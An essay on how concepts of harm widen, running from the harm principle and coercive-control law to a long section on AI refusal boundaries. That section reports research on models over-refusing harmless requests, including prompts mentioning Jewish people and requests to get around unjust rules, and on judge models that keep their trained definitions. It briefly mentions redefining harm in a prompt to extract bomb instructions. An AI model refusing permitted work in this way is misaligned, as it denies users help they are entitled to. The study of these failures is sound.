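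Once nearly every disputed activity had a plausible harm argument against it, the requirement of harm excluded almost nothing. People then argued about which harms occurred, how large they were and how they compared, but the harm principle gives no method for comparing them. Feinberg had conceded that legislators must weigh harms with their own fallible judgement. Opponents of prohibition who had once called smoking marijuana a victimless crime now promoted "harm reduction" and counted the damage done by the war on drugs.

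Only some of these arguments widen the concept of harm. Robbery and AIDS are harms by anyone's definition, and the new claim was about their causes, which researchers can test. MacKinnon's claim that pornography harms all women by shaping their identity comes closer to horizontal creep.

Harcourt did not claim that harm arguments produced more enforcement, and he said repeatedly that political and social factors might matter more. He even thought the collapse of the harm principle might be beneficial, because people who saw harm on both sides of a question might choose narrower remedies than a general ban.

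### Can the principle be repaired?

Harcourt considered two replies himself. One is that the liberals of the 1960s had some facts wrong, and that the harm principle still protects questionable but harmless conduct, such as lying without fraud. The other is that people should check harm claims more strictly. He had already checked the claim about prostitution, using the political scientist Wesley Skogan's data on American neighbourhoods, and found a correlation with robbery of −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. On that evidence, the "broken windows" case against prostitution is weak.

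He thought neither reply was enough, because most human activities involve some harm. In his view, earlier liberals had kept the list of harms short only by relying on other values: human self-development for Mill, the avoidance of suffering for Hart, and respect for persons for Feinberg. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz the related view that judgements about harm depend on prior judgements about rights. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, argues for abandoning the principle because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage.

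The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch would rather add the missing values to the harm principle. In *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory* (2014), he objects that Harcourt never considered adding rules about when it is fair to hold one person responsible for harm that another person goes on to cause. A woman soliciting on a street has not endorsed a robber's choice to rob someone there, so the robbery is no reason to punish her, even if her presence made it more likely. Von Hirsch would also require the conduct to be wrong in itself. These limits work well against the "broken windows" argument but less well against the bathhouse closures, where the harm did not depend on anyone else's crime.

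Another repair is to separate whether conduct is harmful from whether making it a crime would prevent harm, as Edwards does in *Harm Principles*. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, likewise complain that theorists slide between at least two distinct principles. Edwards defends the version about prevention. One objection to it is that a ban on carrot juice might well prevent harm if enough people were traumatised by the thought of others drinking it. He answers that a complete principle must also compare a ban with other ways of preventing the harm and with doing nothing.

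Edwards also describes the criminal law as a clumsy tool. A prisoner may suffer abuse from other inmates, leave his family without his income, and never resume his career. An investigation that comes to nothing can still damage the suspect's prospects, and cautious people may give up lawful activities that resemble a forbidden one. Legislators have little control over who suffers these effects.

A wider definition of harm, applied consistently, covers more of the harm that intervention causes as well as more of the harm it prevents. If distress is harm, so is the distress of a family under investigation, and if missed benefits are harm, so is losing the chance of a career because of a conviction. The wider definition favours intervention only when an institution counts the harms it has a mandate to prevent and overlooks those it causes, which is easy to do when it gets little feedback.

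### Broad concepts and the wish to punish

Psychologists have tested a smaller part of the causal claim by asking whether people with broader concepts of harm want more done about harm. In *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*, Chan and Haslam (2019) recruited 255 American online workers and analysed the answers of 201. Participants rated whether ten short stories were examples of sexual harassment and whether ten others were examples of gender discrimination. They then judged a possibly sexist incident at work involving a woman and her male colleagues.

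People with broader concepts of sexism saw the woman as more deserving of moral concern and the men as more responsible. According to Haslam and colleagues' summary, these people were also more likely to think that she deserved compensation and that the men had acted deliberately and deserved punishment. Concept breadth predicted judgements of the woman and the men better than anything else the researchers measured.

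The study is suggestive but small, and Chan and Haslam said that it needed replication. It is unsurprising that a person who counts many ambiguous stories as sexism will count one more and then blame the men in it. The researchers excluded 34 people for calling plainly innocent stories sexist. Some of them were probably careless, but others may have held the broadest concepts, so the study offers little evidence about people with such broad concepts. Most importantly, participants risked nothing by recommending punishment and had no power to impose it.

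A desire to preserve existing social hierarchies may also explain part of the result. In *Himpathy and status*, Weaving, Haslam and Fine argue that people with this desire treat men who commit sexual harassment more leniently, especially high-status men. Such people might also define sexism narrowly. If so, persuading them to adopt a broader definition would not necessarily make them more willing to punish.

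Evidence about behaviour is scarcer. Chan and Haslam cite a 2017 study by Schroeder, Morris and Flack, who found that parents with broad concepts of bullying made more complaints about it, which place real demands on schools. But the causation could run the other way, since a parent who has had to complain several times may come to define bullying more broadly.

### Broad concepts and the wish for help

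People can also seek intervention themselves. Jesse Tse and Nick Haslam asked Asian and White Americans how broadly they defined mental disorder and how they felt about seeking professional help. According to Haslam and colleagues, people with broader concepts had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. The Asian American participants tended to hold narrower concepts, which partly accounted for their less favourable attitudes.

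This makes sense, because few people ask a doctor about something they do not regard as a medical problem. But people who approve of therapy may still be unable to afford it or find a therapist. The comparison was also made at a single point in time, so it cannot rule out that people who already trusted the mental health professions picked up their broader vocabulary as a result.

Haslam and colleagues leave open whether the association is beneficial, since that depends on how many of the people who seek help need it, as with awareness campaigns. Either way, the definition works through the person's own choice, so it threatens liberty much less than a broader basis for punishment would.

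### When a wider word weakens the case for acting

In 2023 Brodie Dakin and colleagues, including Haslam, published five experiments with about 1,800 Americans that point in the opposite direction. Some participants learned about workplace bullying or trauma from severe, typical examples, others from marginal examples, and others from a mixture. Those given marginal examples tended to see the harm as less serious. Because the researchers assigned the examples at random, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. However, a few minutes of reading does not closely resemble decades of gradual change.

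The finding is compatible with Chan and Haslam's. Chan and Haslam asked about a single ambiguous incident, which a person with a broad concept is more likely to condemn. Dakin's team asked about a category, which seems milder when it includes mild cases. A manager might therefore discipline an employee for a joke he would once have ignored, yet care less about the company's policy on bullying in general.

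A wider definition could increase intervention overall while reducing it in the worst cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that a school counts only its 10 worst incidents as bullying, and staff act on 9 of them. The school then widens the definition to cover 50 incidents. Staff now take the word less seriously and act on 20 of the 50, without regard to severity. Interventions have more than doubled, but on average staff deal with only 4 of the 10 worst incidents, so parents' complaints of interference and of neglect could both be justified.

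### Coercive control in England and Wales

Domestic abuse law is a case where a wider definition did lead to a new power. The British government's working definition of domestic violence already included psychological and financial abuse, but it referred to incidents. In 2013 ministers widened it to include patterns of controlling or coercive behaviour, and legislation followed in stages.

| When | What changed | New power |
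|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | The official definition added patterns of control and abuse of 16- and 17-year-olds | None |
| March 2014 | Police throughout England and Wales could bar a suspected abuser from a home for 48 hours | Only after violence or a threat of violence |
| December 2015 | Controlling or coercive behaviour became a crime | Up to five years in prison |
| October 2021 | A statutory definition of domestic abuse took effect, treating affected children as victims | None by itself |
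| April 2023 | The 2015 offence came to cover former partners who live apart | The same offence, for more people |

The idea owed much to the American sociologist Evan Stark, who argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that many abusers dominate their partners mainly by taking away their freedom. Such a man might keep his wife's wages, check her phone and forbid her to see her sister, without ever hitting her. Harassment law offered her little protection while they lived together, because the Court of Appeal had been reluctant to apply it to continuing relationships in *R v Curtis* (2010) and *R v Widdows* (2011).

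Parliament limited the new offence to behaviour that is repeated or continuous and has a serious effect on the victim. The effect is serious if she fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life. The offender must know, or ought to know, that his behaviour will have this effect. Where the victim did not fear violence, the accused has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable. A man who manages the bank account of a wife with dementia could rely on this defence.

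According to the Office for National Statistics, police recorded 4,246 of these offences in the year to March 2017, 24,856 in the year to March 2020 and 45,310 in the year to March 2024. The count rose almost sixfold between 2017 and 2020, although the definition in the 2015 Act did not change. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers both reported and unreported abuse, showed no comparable rise in domestic abuse over the same period. The increase in recorded offences therefore probably reflects, at least in part, greater awareness among victims and police.

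Courts convicted far fewer people, roughly 300 in 2019, or fewer than two for every hundred offences that police recorded at about that time. The comparison is rough, because cases take months and the conviction figure leaves out people whose main offence was something else, such as assault. But it shows how large the gap between recorded offences and convictions can be. Victims often withdraw, and prosecutors have to prove a pattern of behaviour from messages, bank statements and friends' accounts.

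Critics had worried that the offence would criminalise unhappy relationships, or that abusers would use it to accuse their victims. Others doubted that it would help. In 2018 the criminologist Sandra Walklate and colleagues questioned whether more law was the answer, given how poorly the criminal justice system already served many victims. The low number of convictions gives little support to the fear that courts would punish ordinary quarrels. But conviction figures don't measure how many people were needlessly investigated, which Edwards would count as a harm.

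The 2023 extension is a weaker test. Recorded offences rose by only about 3.5% in the following year, from 43,774 to 45,310. The Home Office changed its rules for counting these offences around the same time, so the comparison is unreliable. Police could already use stalking and harassment laws against former partners, so the wider offence may have added few cases they could not have pursued before.

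### A wider definition that found someone a home

A wider definition of the same abuse helped one group of victims without punishing anyone. In 2008 a woman named Yemshaw left her husband and took their two young children with her. She told Hounslow council that he shouted at her, gave her no housekeeping money and might take the children away, but had never hit her. The council decided she could reasonably go home and was therefore not homeless.

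In January 2011 the Supreme Court held that "domestic violence" in the Housing Act 1996 included threatening or intimidating behaviour and other abuse that could cause harm, and told the council to reconsider Yemshaw's case. Lord Brown, one of the judges, accepted the result but seriously doubted that Parliament had meant anything beyond physical violence. The ruling was a clear case of horizontal creep. It strengthened Yemshaw's claim to housing without penalising her husband or requiring that he be found guilty of anything.

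Such help can still disadvantage others, because councils have too few homes and each family that qualifies under a broader definition may delay another. People who lose out have a reasonable complaint, but it concerns priorities, and the remedy is to grade cases by need or build more houses. Harcourt's worry about the harm principle hardly applies, since Mill's rule restricts coercion and leaves governments free to offer help.

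### Acting first and finding the harm later

In some of Harcourt's examples, the power to intervene existed long before anyone used the new argument. Chicago's residents voted their neighbourhoods dry under a 1933 law that the state legislature amended in 1995. New York's police had always been able to arrest people for prostitution, but from the mid-1940s to 1980 judges read the law narrowly and often found the evidence insufficient, which amounted to decriminalisation. In 1994 the city began a crackdown on street prostitution and arrested more than 9,500 prostitutes and clients.

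Mayor Rudolph Giuliani justified this kind of policing as a way to prevent murder and robbery, and he may well have believed that it was. But the harm claim justified the use of an existing power and did not create a new one, and Harcourt expressly declined to say that the claim caused the crackdown. A politician who wanted cleaner streets for other reasons, such as tourism, would have had good reason to make the same claim.

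One way to detect this kind of justification is to see what happens when the evidence for it turns out to be weak. Von Hirsch describes how Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's ban on incest, citing both supposed genetic damage and the nation's moral heritage. The dissenting judge, Winfried Hassemer, had commissioned a study from a leading criminology institute, which found little convincing evidence of such damage. Because the majority upheld the ban despite this finding, they seem to have had another reason for it and would probably have voted the same way without the harm claim.

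A claim of harm that someone adopts for convenience can still affect later decisions. Officials elsewhere can borrow it, and a successor who sincerely believes it may apply it to conduct its inventor never had in mind. A school that already wanted to ban fizzy drinks could call them a safeguarding matter to win over reluctant parents, and its next head teacher might take the phrase seriously and restrict packed lunches too. The wish to intervene can therefore widen the definition, and the wider definition can then lead to more intervention, so the order of events at the start does not establish what drives the later steps.

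### When the definition changes what officials do

The cases suggest that a wider definition has the most effect on intervention when the label carries authority, the institution can easily act on it, and no one else can refuse. Each condition is a matter of degree. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of examples and has not been tested.

The 2013 definition of domestic abuse had almost no legal force of its own. It changed what agencies looked for and recorded, but police could still remove a suspected abuser from his home only after violence or a threat of it. Parliament had to create an offence based on the new definition before officers could arrest anyone under it. By contrast, once a council accepted that abuse without violence counted, the Housing Act already specified what the council owed the victim. When a definition is part of an existing rule, a change to it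 takes effect immediately, sometimes without any debate about the consequences, because the rule itself was debated years earlier.

Police records of coercive control rose much faster than convictions partly because an officer can record an offence quickly, while proving one can take months. Arresting someone for soliciting also takes little work, because the officer often witnesses the offence. Because notes and meetings take less work than referrals to social workers, a school that widens its idea of harm will probably write many more notes and hold more meetings before it makes many more referrals. Safetyism's feedback loop is limited in the same way, because a university can easily remove a book but cannot protect every student from every upsetting remark. Funding that rises with the number of cases makes it easier to act.

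Judges can limit intervention by refusing to go along with it, as they did with prostitution in New York. The police had much the same authority over prostitution in the 1960s as in the 1990s, but arrests were largely pointless when judges threw out the cases. By the late 1990s judges had become less likely to release prostitutes without a jail sentence, and arrests had more effect.

A refusal to intervene holds up best when it does not depend on denying the harm. In the 1980s Indianapolis adopted an anti-pornography ordinance based on MacKinnon's proposals, and a federal appeals court struck it down. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's premise that pornography helps to keep women subordinate, but held that this only demonstrated its power as speech, which the American constitution protects. A wider definition of harm would not have changed the result.

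## How AI systems acquire a harm concept and whether it drifts

Judge Easterbrook could accept a wide claim of harm and still strike down the ordinance, because he also had to test it against the Constitution. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply, usually has no such second stage. If it classes a request as harmful, it tends to refuse, and the refusal has almost no consequences for its developer. A broader concept of harm therefore tends to lead directly to more refusals. Developers and legislators describe harm in documents, but a model learns most of its concept from examples, which do not always match those documents.

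### What developers and legislators have written

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document called Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, and otherwise relies on Claude's judgement rather than a one-sentence definition of harm. It asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented.

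Under this approach, distress alone rarely makes an answer harmful. Anthropic wants Claude to tell people unwelcome truths tactfully, and considers it dishonest to placate them with deliberately vague answers. Users can ask for swearing or harsh criticism of their work, which resembles Feinberg's rule that offence does not count when a person has consented to it. Anthropic's position on health is close to Mill's. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should generally favour his autonomy. Yet Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing and to avoid encouraging reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection.

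Anthropic's first constitution, from May 2023, was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a model compared two answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. One principle favoured the answer less likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience, and another favoured the answer with fewer stereotypes and "microaggressions". The comparison had no minimum severity, so even very slight offence could decide the choice. Anthropic reported that models trained this way sometimes became judgmental, and it added principles to encourage proportionate responses.

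OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives separate rules for different kinds of content and situations rather than a one-sentence definition of harm. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told models not to produce erotica, extreme gore or slurs. In February 2025 it allowed exceptions for scientific, historical, news and creative work. In October 2025 it extended its guidance on suicide and self-harm to users who show signs of delusion or mania, and added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Two months later it added stricter principles for users under 18, covering subjects such as romantic role-play and body image.

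Only some of these additions widen the concept of harm. Nearly everyone already regarded a psychotic episode as harmful, but there was new evidence that long conversations with a chatbot might contribute to one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Emotional reliance is closer to horizontal creep. People who agree about the facts of a lonely man's life could still disagree about whether talking to a chatbot every evening leaves him worse off or gives him some company.

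The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that psychological harm covers adverse effects on mental health and emotional wellbeing, and that it can build up gradually before anyone notices. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may suffer stress while they quit, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm because the stress is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

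In that example, distress counts as a harm, but a health benefit outweighs it. It is a little surprising that the user's own wish to keep smoking gets hardly any weight.

The table compares the earlier and later texts.

| Text | What became narrower | What became wider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 to 2026 | Slight offence no longer decides between answers | Unhealthy reliance and long-term wellbeing receive much more attention |
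| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2024 to 2025 | Erotica and gore became acceptable in some settings | Guidance came to cover mania, delusion and emotional reliance |
| EU ban on manipulative AI, 2021 proposal to 2024 Act | "Harm" became "significant harm" | Financial harm joined physical and psychological harm |

The categories of harm expanded in some ways and narrowed in others. Developers relaxed their rules on offence while adding rules on mental health, and legislators covered more kinds of harm while raising the threshold. These changes are not drift, because identifiable people made them on known dates.

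In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of work on language models, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how to build models that actively contribute to human flourishing as well as preventing harm. They say the best approach depends on whom developers ask and how they define harm and benefit. Anthropic has partly accepted the idea, since it treats an unhelpful answer as a real drawback and never as automatically safe. Counting missed benefits makes refusal harder to justify for a model that only answers requests, but it could justify more intervention by a system with a mandate to improve people's lives whether or not they had asked.

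### How a refusal boundary forms

Developers train a model to act on a description of harm mainly by giving it examples. They pair harmful requests with polite refusals, then adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is likely to refuse such requests. The line between what the model answers and what it refuses is called its refusal boundary. Developers do not set this boundary directly. Whether the model refuses a new request depends on how closely that request resembles the ones used in training.

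Over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The usual example is "How to kill a Python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how over-refusal arises by training three small open models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest learned to refuse about 75%. All three also began to refuse more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful, and the two refusal rates rose together as training continued.

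The explanation depends on how training on one request affects the response to another. In simplified form,

change in P(refusal to x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful request in the training data, x′ is any other request, and K measures how similar the two are to the model during training. A request's gradient is the set of small adjustments to the weights that would most change the model's response to it. When the gradients of the two requests point in similar directions, K is large, and an adjustment that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

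In an invented example, a model checks whether a request contains a violent word and whether it has a harmful purpose. It adds the weights of whichever features are present, subtracts 3 to get a score s, and refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). Both weights start at zero, so the model at first refuses about 5% of all requests. Every harmful request in its training data has both features, so training raises both weights equally, say to 2. If the developer then adds harmless requests that contain violent words, training might reduce the weight on the word to 0.5 and raise the weight on the purpose to 3.5.

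| Request | Before training | After harmful examples only | After adding harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a neighbour | 5% | 73% | 73% |
| How to kill a Python process | 5% | 27% | 8% |
| How a hurricane forms | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The purpose and the word always occurred together in the harmful examples, so those examples alone could not teach the model to rely on the purpose rather than the word. Lu and colleagues found the same difficulty in real models, which have far more features. Across 25 harmful requests and 25 that only looked harmful, K stayed high throughout training. One of the models briefly had about a 10% probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes.

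To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues add a stage before refusal training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request. They report that this reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe. One of their five tests of over-refusal, XSTest, is a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and they also used those questions in the extra stage. The other four tests are therefore better evidence that the method works on requests the model has not seen. Their mathematical analysis considers only the first fragment of each reply, which usually determines whether the model refuses.

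### Training on one topic, refusing many

Training a model to refuse harmful requests on one subject can also affect its answers on others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about elections. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse harmful political requests, and its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three tests not specifically about politics, the share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

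The same model refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2% before training. A model that refuses nearly everything will rarely say anything dangerous, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the improvement in safety from the general rise in refusals.

They had more success with matched pairs, in which a harmful political request and a harmless one concerned the same subject. On a test of 1,539 new pairs, adding this kind of example to training reduced refusals of the harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, or about 443 fewer mistakes. Refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the model answered about 64 more requests that it should have refused. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how bad those 64 answers were. The researchers caution that their training sets differed in more than one respect, so they cannot attribute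 the whole improvement to the pairs.

Over-refusal differs from the concept creep that Haslam described. Psychologists who counted shunning as bullying believed that it was bullying and could give reasons, whereas nobody who trains a model believes that stopping a Python process is violent. The model's boundary is in the wrong place, and it can stay there for years.

### How much models differ

Some developers misplace the boundary more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models on four sets of prompts and collected more than seven million responses. Two of the 21 models also sorted the responses, including their own, into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows results for five of the models on one set of prompts.

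| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B made very few mistakes of either kind, so a developer can prevent harm without accepting many needless refusals. Airavata made many of both. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), though with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

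An earlier and larger comparison seems to contradict this. Cui and others found a correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models, as cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026). The two studies examined different models and scored safety differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a harmful request as safe, while a score based on refusals is highest for a model that refuses everything. Both results could therefore be right. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, but a model can avoid harmful replies without refusing so often.

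Some subjects trigger more refusals than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that he was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Presumably such words had appeared mostly in hateful examples during its training, much as violent words had appeared only in threats in the invented model's training.

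A model may refuse a request that it has not classed as harmful. Pattison and colleagues asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority to impose them. The models refused 75.4% of the time, including when the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they acknowledged the reasons against the rule, but they often declined anyway. The researchers also cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The range of requests that models refuse may therefore include those that break a rule as well as those that hurt someone, which is broader than any range the developers' documents describe.

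This last study is limited because one language model wrote the cases and another judged the answers, and because people may disagree about which rules are unjust. The researchers tried to exclude debatable cases, but a developer could still reasonably want a model to be cautious about one-sided complaints.

### Comments that contain nothing offensive

Companies also use language models to moderate online posts, and a model that defines harm too broadly will remove harmless comments. The common explanation for these mistakes is that models react to swear words and slurs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* by dividing comments that human annotators had judged harmless into those with offensive terms and those without.

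GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive term. But comments without such terms were far more common and made up about half of its mistakes. One older model flagged the comment "Yes you are." when it appeared on its own, an error that a word filter could not have caused.

To look for other causes of the models' mistakes, Wang and colleagues asked the models to imagine who had written each comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes involved politics, conspiracy theories and debate more often for wrongly flagged comments than for comments the models had passed. This does not prove that the models relied on such scenes when flagging comments, but the researchers also found that placing different topics in front of the comments changed how often the models made mistakes.

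GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes overall than the weaker models, but its mistakes were more strongly linked to particular topics. A better model may therefore have a narrower concept of harm in general and still be too strict about politics.

There is less evidence that models mistake strong emotion for harm. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) cites research suggesting that they flag intense or sensitive language even in supportive conversations, but does not test this. The worry is reasonable because people describing abuse may use many of the same words as people committing it.

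### Judges that keep their old definition

If a model draws the line between safe and unsafe in the wrong place, the obvious solution is to tell it where the line should be. Developers now rely heavily on "judge" models, which label requests or answers safe or unsafe, and often include a definition of safety in the instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 such judges follow the definition they receive.

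Removing the definition made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they had been using a definition learned in training. The researchers then changed the rules. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. On prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new rules, but they changed only about 5%.

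The judges could understand the rules well enough. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. Some did not, including the Claude models, which got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when the prompts were dangerous but had nothing to do with sport, apparently because they kept calling dangerous things unsafe whatever the rule was.

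The judges responded better to new facts than to new definitions. The researchers wrote English prompts that used slang or referred to events too recent for most of the judges to have learned about. Explaining the unfamiliar terms improved the judges' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by about 10%. The judges are rather like the person who accepts all the current evidence but still holds the old rule, so a new definition barely changes her verdict on a case.

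A model's resistance to new definitions of harm has advantages. If a sentence in a prompt could redefine harm, anyone who wanted instructions for making a bomb could begin by declaring bombs safe. The resistance also protects against one kind of drift, because careless wording in a prompt will not greatly change what the model treats as harmful. But a hospital or newspaper that writes its own definition may unknowingly get the developer's instead.

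### Are models stricter than people?

AI systems' concept of harm does not drift consistently. Muminovic collected 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two people labelled each comment, and three models then did the same after a short instruction that did not define harm.

| Who judged | Comments judged harmful | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
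| Human annotators | 1,334 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,521 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,265 | 3.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,044 | 2.2% |

Gemini's harm concept was somewhat wider than the annotators', and Claude's was clearly narrower, which is evidence against the idea that language models always err on the side of caution. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones. The comparison also relied on only two annotators, and people with broader or narrower concepts of harm would have drawn the line elsewhere.

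For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories and looked for social traits that appeared together unusually often, such as women and administrative jobs. They then asked 247 people in Britain and the same models how far each of more than 1,500 associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. The human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, which means they broadly agreed, with many exceptions.

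In the exceptions, the models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that fairness research and safety training have traditionally concentrated on gender. If that is the cause, a model's harm concept is broader for the kinds of harm its developers have focused on than for others, and a single measure of its breadth would hide the difference.

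### What happens when harm becomes rare

None of these results concerns change over time. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so until they train a new version, what the model counts as harmful can shift only temporarily, in response to the text it is given. People tend to widen a category when clear instances become rare, and researchers have begun to test whether AI systems do the same.

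Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network, with a short memory of recent cases, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. The categories were about equally common in the first 500 training cases, but only one in ten of the next 500 came from the upper half. They then tested the network on 999 cases in which the upper category was rare. It recognised every member of the common category but only 61% of the 161 members of the rare one. The network excluded cases that belonged in the rare category, whereas people would have accepted doubtful cases into it.

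A system trained to make as few errors as possible should tend to favor the more common category when a case is ambiguous. If a case looks equally typical of two equally common categories, either answer will be right half the time, but if one category is nine times as common as the other, choosing it will be right nine times out of ten. A moderation model retrained each year on conversations with less and less abuse could therefore label more ambiguous cases harmless and miss more of the abuse that remained.

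The network had learned from 1,000 correctly labeled cases, including the 500 in which one category was rare, so it more closely resembles the participants whom Lyu and colleagues told whether each answer was right. Those participants also narrowed the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor instead compare the network to people who receive no feedback, because it got none during the test. They warn that a larger or different network might behave differently.

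Language models provide some indirect evidence on drift. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. They varied the harmful share of each list from 5% to 50%. When the models saw sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3, for example, flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech collection where annotators had marked 38%. In long lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, whether high or low.

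The models showed little of the drift seen in Levari's students. As harmful sentences became scarce, the models did not flag many milder ones in their place, and the share they flagged did not stay far above the true share. But they were better at estimating how much harm a list contained than at identifying the harmful sentences. They often flagged the wrong sentences, and when the researchers added more harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones, the models missed more of the harmful ones.

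Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study falls short of testing drift because they did not check whether the models judged the same borderline sentence differently in a mostly harmful list than in a mostly harmless one. The models also saw each list all at once, whereas Levari's students judged dots one at a time. A closer imitation of his experiment would give a model hundreds of cases in sequence, keep its earlier answers visible to it, and gradually remove the severe cases.

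### How drift could still occur

There is little evidence that harm concepts drift between model versions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that successive Llama models refused slightly more of the harmless prompts in one set, rising from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen models remained permissive throughout. Results were generally stable within each family of models. A difference of two percentage points between models of different sizes and training data is weak evidence of a trend, but a real one could develop in several ways.

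Human labels are the most direct source of a model's concept of harm. Developers pay people to mark examples as harmful or harmless, and the model learns to define harm as broadly as they do. As models become safer, annotators who review their answers will see fewer severe cases, and nobody can tell them which of their doubtful judgements were right. Under the same conditions, the students in Levari's experiments began to see harmless faces as threatening. If annotators react the same way, they will mark a slightly wider range of examples as harmful each year, even if their instructions stay the same. The experiments did not involve professional annotators, so this remains a prediction.

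Models also learn from other models. Lu and colleagues used refusals written by GPT-4o, and López-Ávila and colleagues used a separate safety model to select refusals good enough to train on. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless requests close to the boundary, and each new model refuses everything its predecessor refused plus a tenth of the rest. The first model refuses 100 of them, the second 190, the third 271 and the fifth about 410. The rate of one-tenth is invented, but it matters less than the assumption that every error goes in the same direction. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

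Copying could also prevent change. López-Ávila and colleagues observe that if developers define safety as agreement with an existing safety model, they cannot express any boundary that model does not contain. The rigid judges in Alloula's study would also resist a change that their developers wanted. An outdated definition might therefore survive through many generations of models.

Finally, developers add categories after something goes wrong, as OpenAI did for delusion and emotional reliance. The new rule is deliberate, but it may also have unintended effects on how the model handles neighbouring requests. For example, a model trained to notice signs of mania might start to treat an excited message about a new business as a symptom. López-Ávila's first model shows that training on a single subject can spread refusals very widely, but the researchers caused this in an experiment, which does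 not show that it happened in any released product.

| Possible cause | Likely direction | What researchers or developers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators widen their own concepts | Wider | People widen categories in experiments; no evidence here that a model inherited the change |
| Models learn from other models' judgements | Wider, narrower or fixed | The practice is in use; no evidence here that errors compound |
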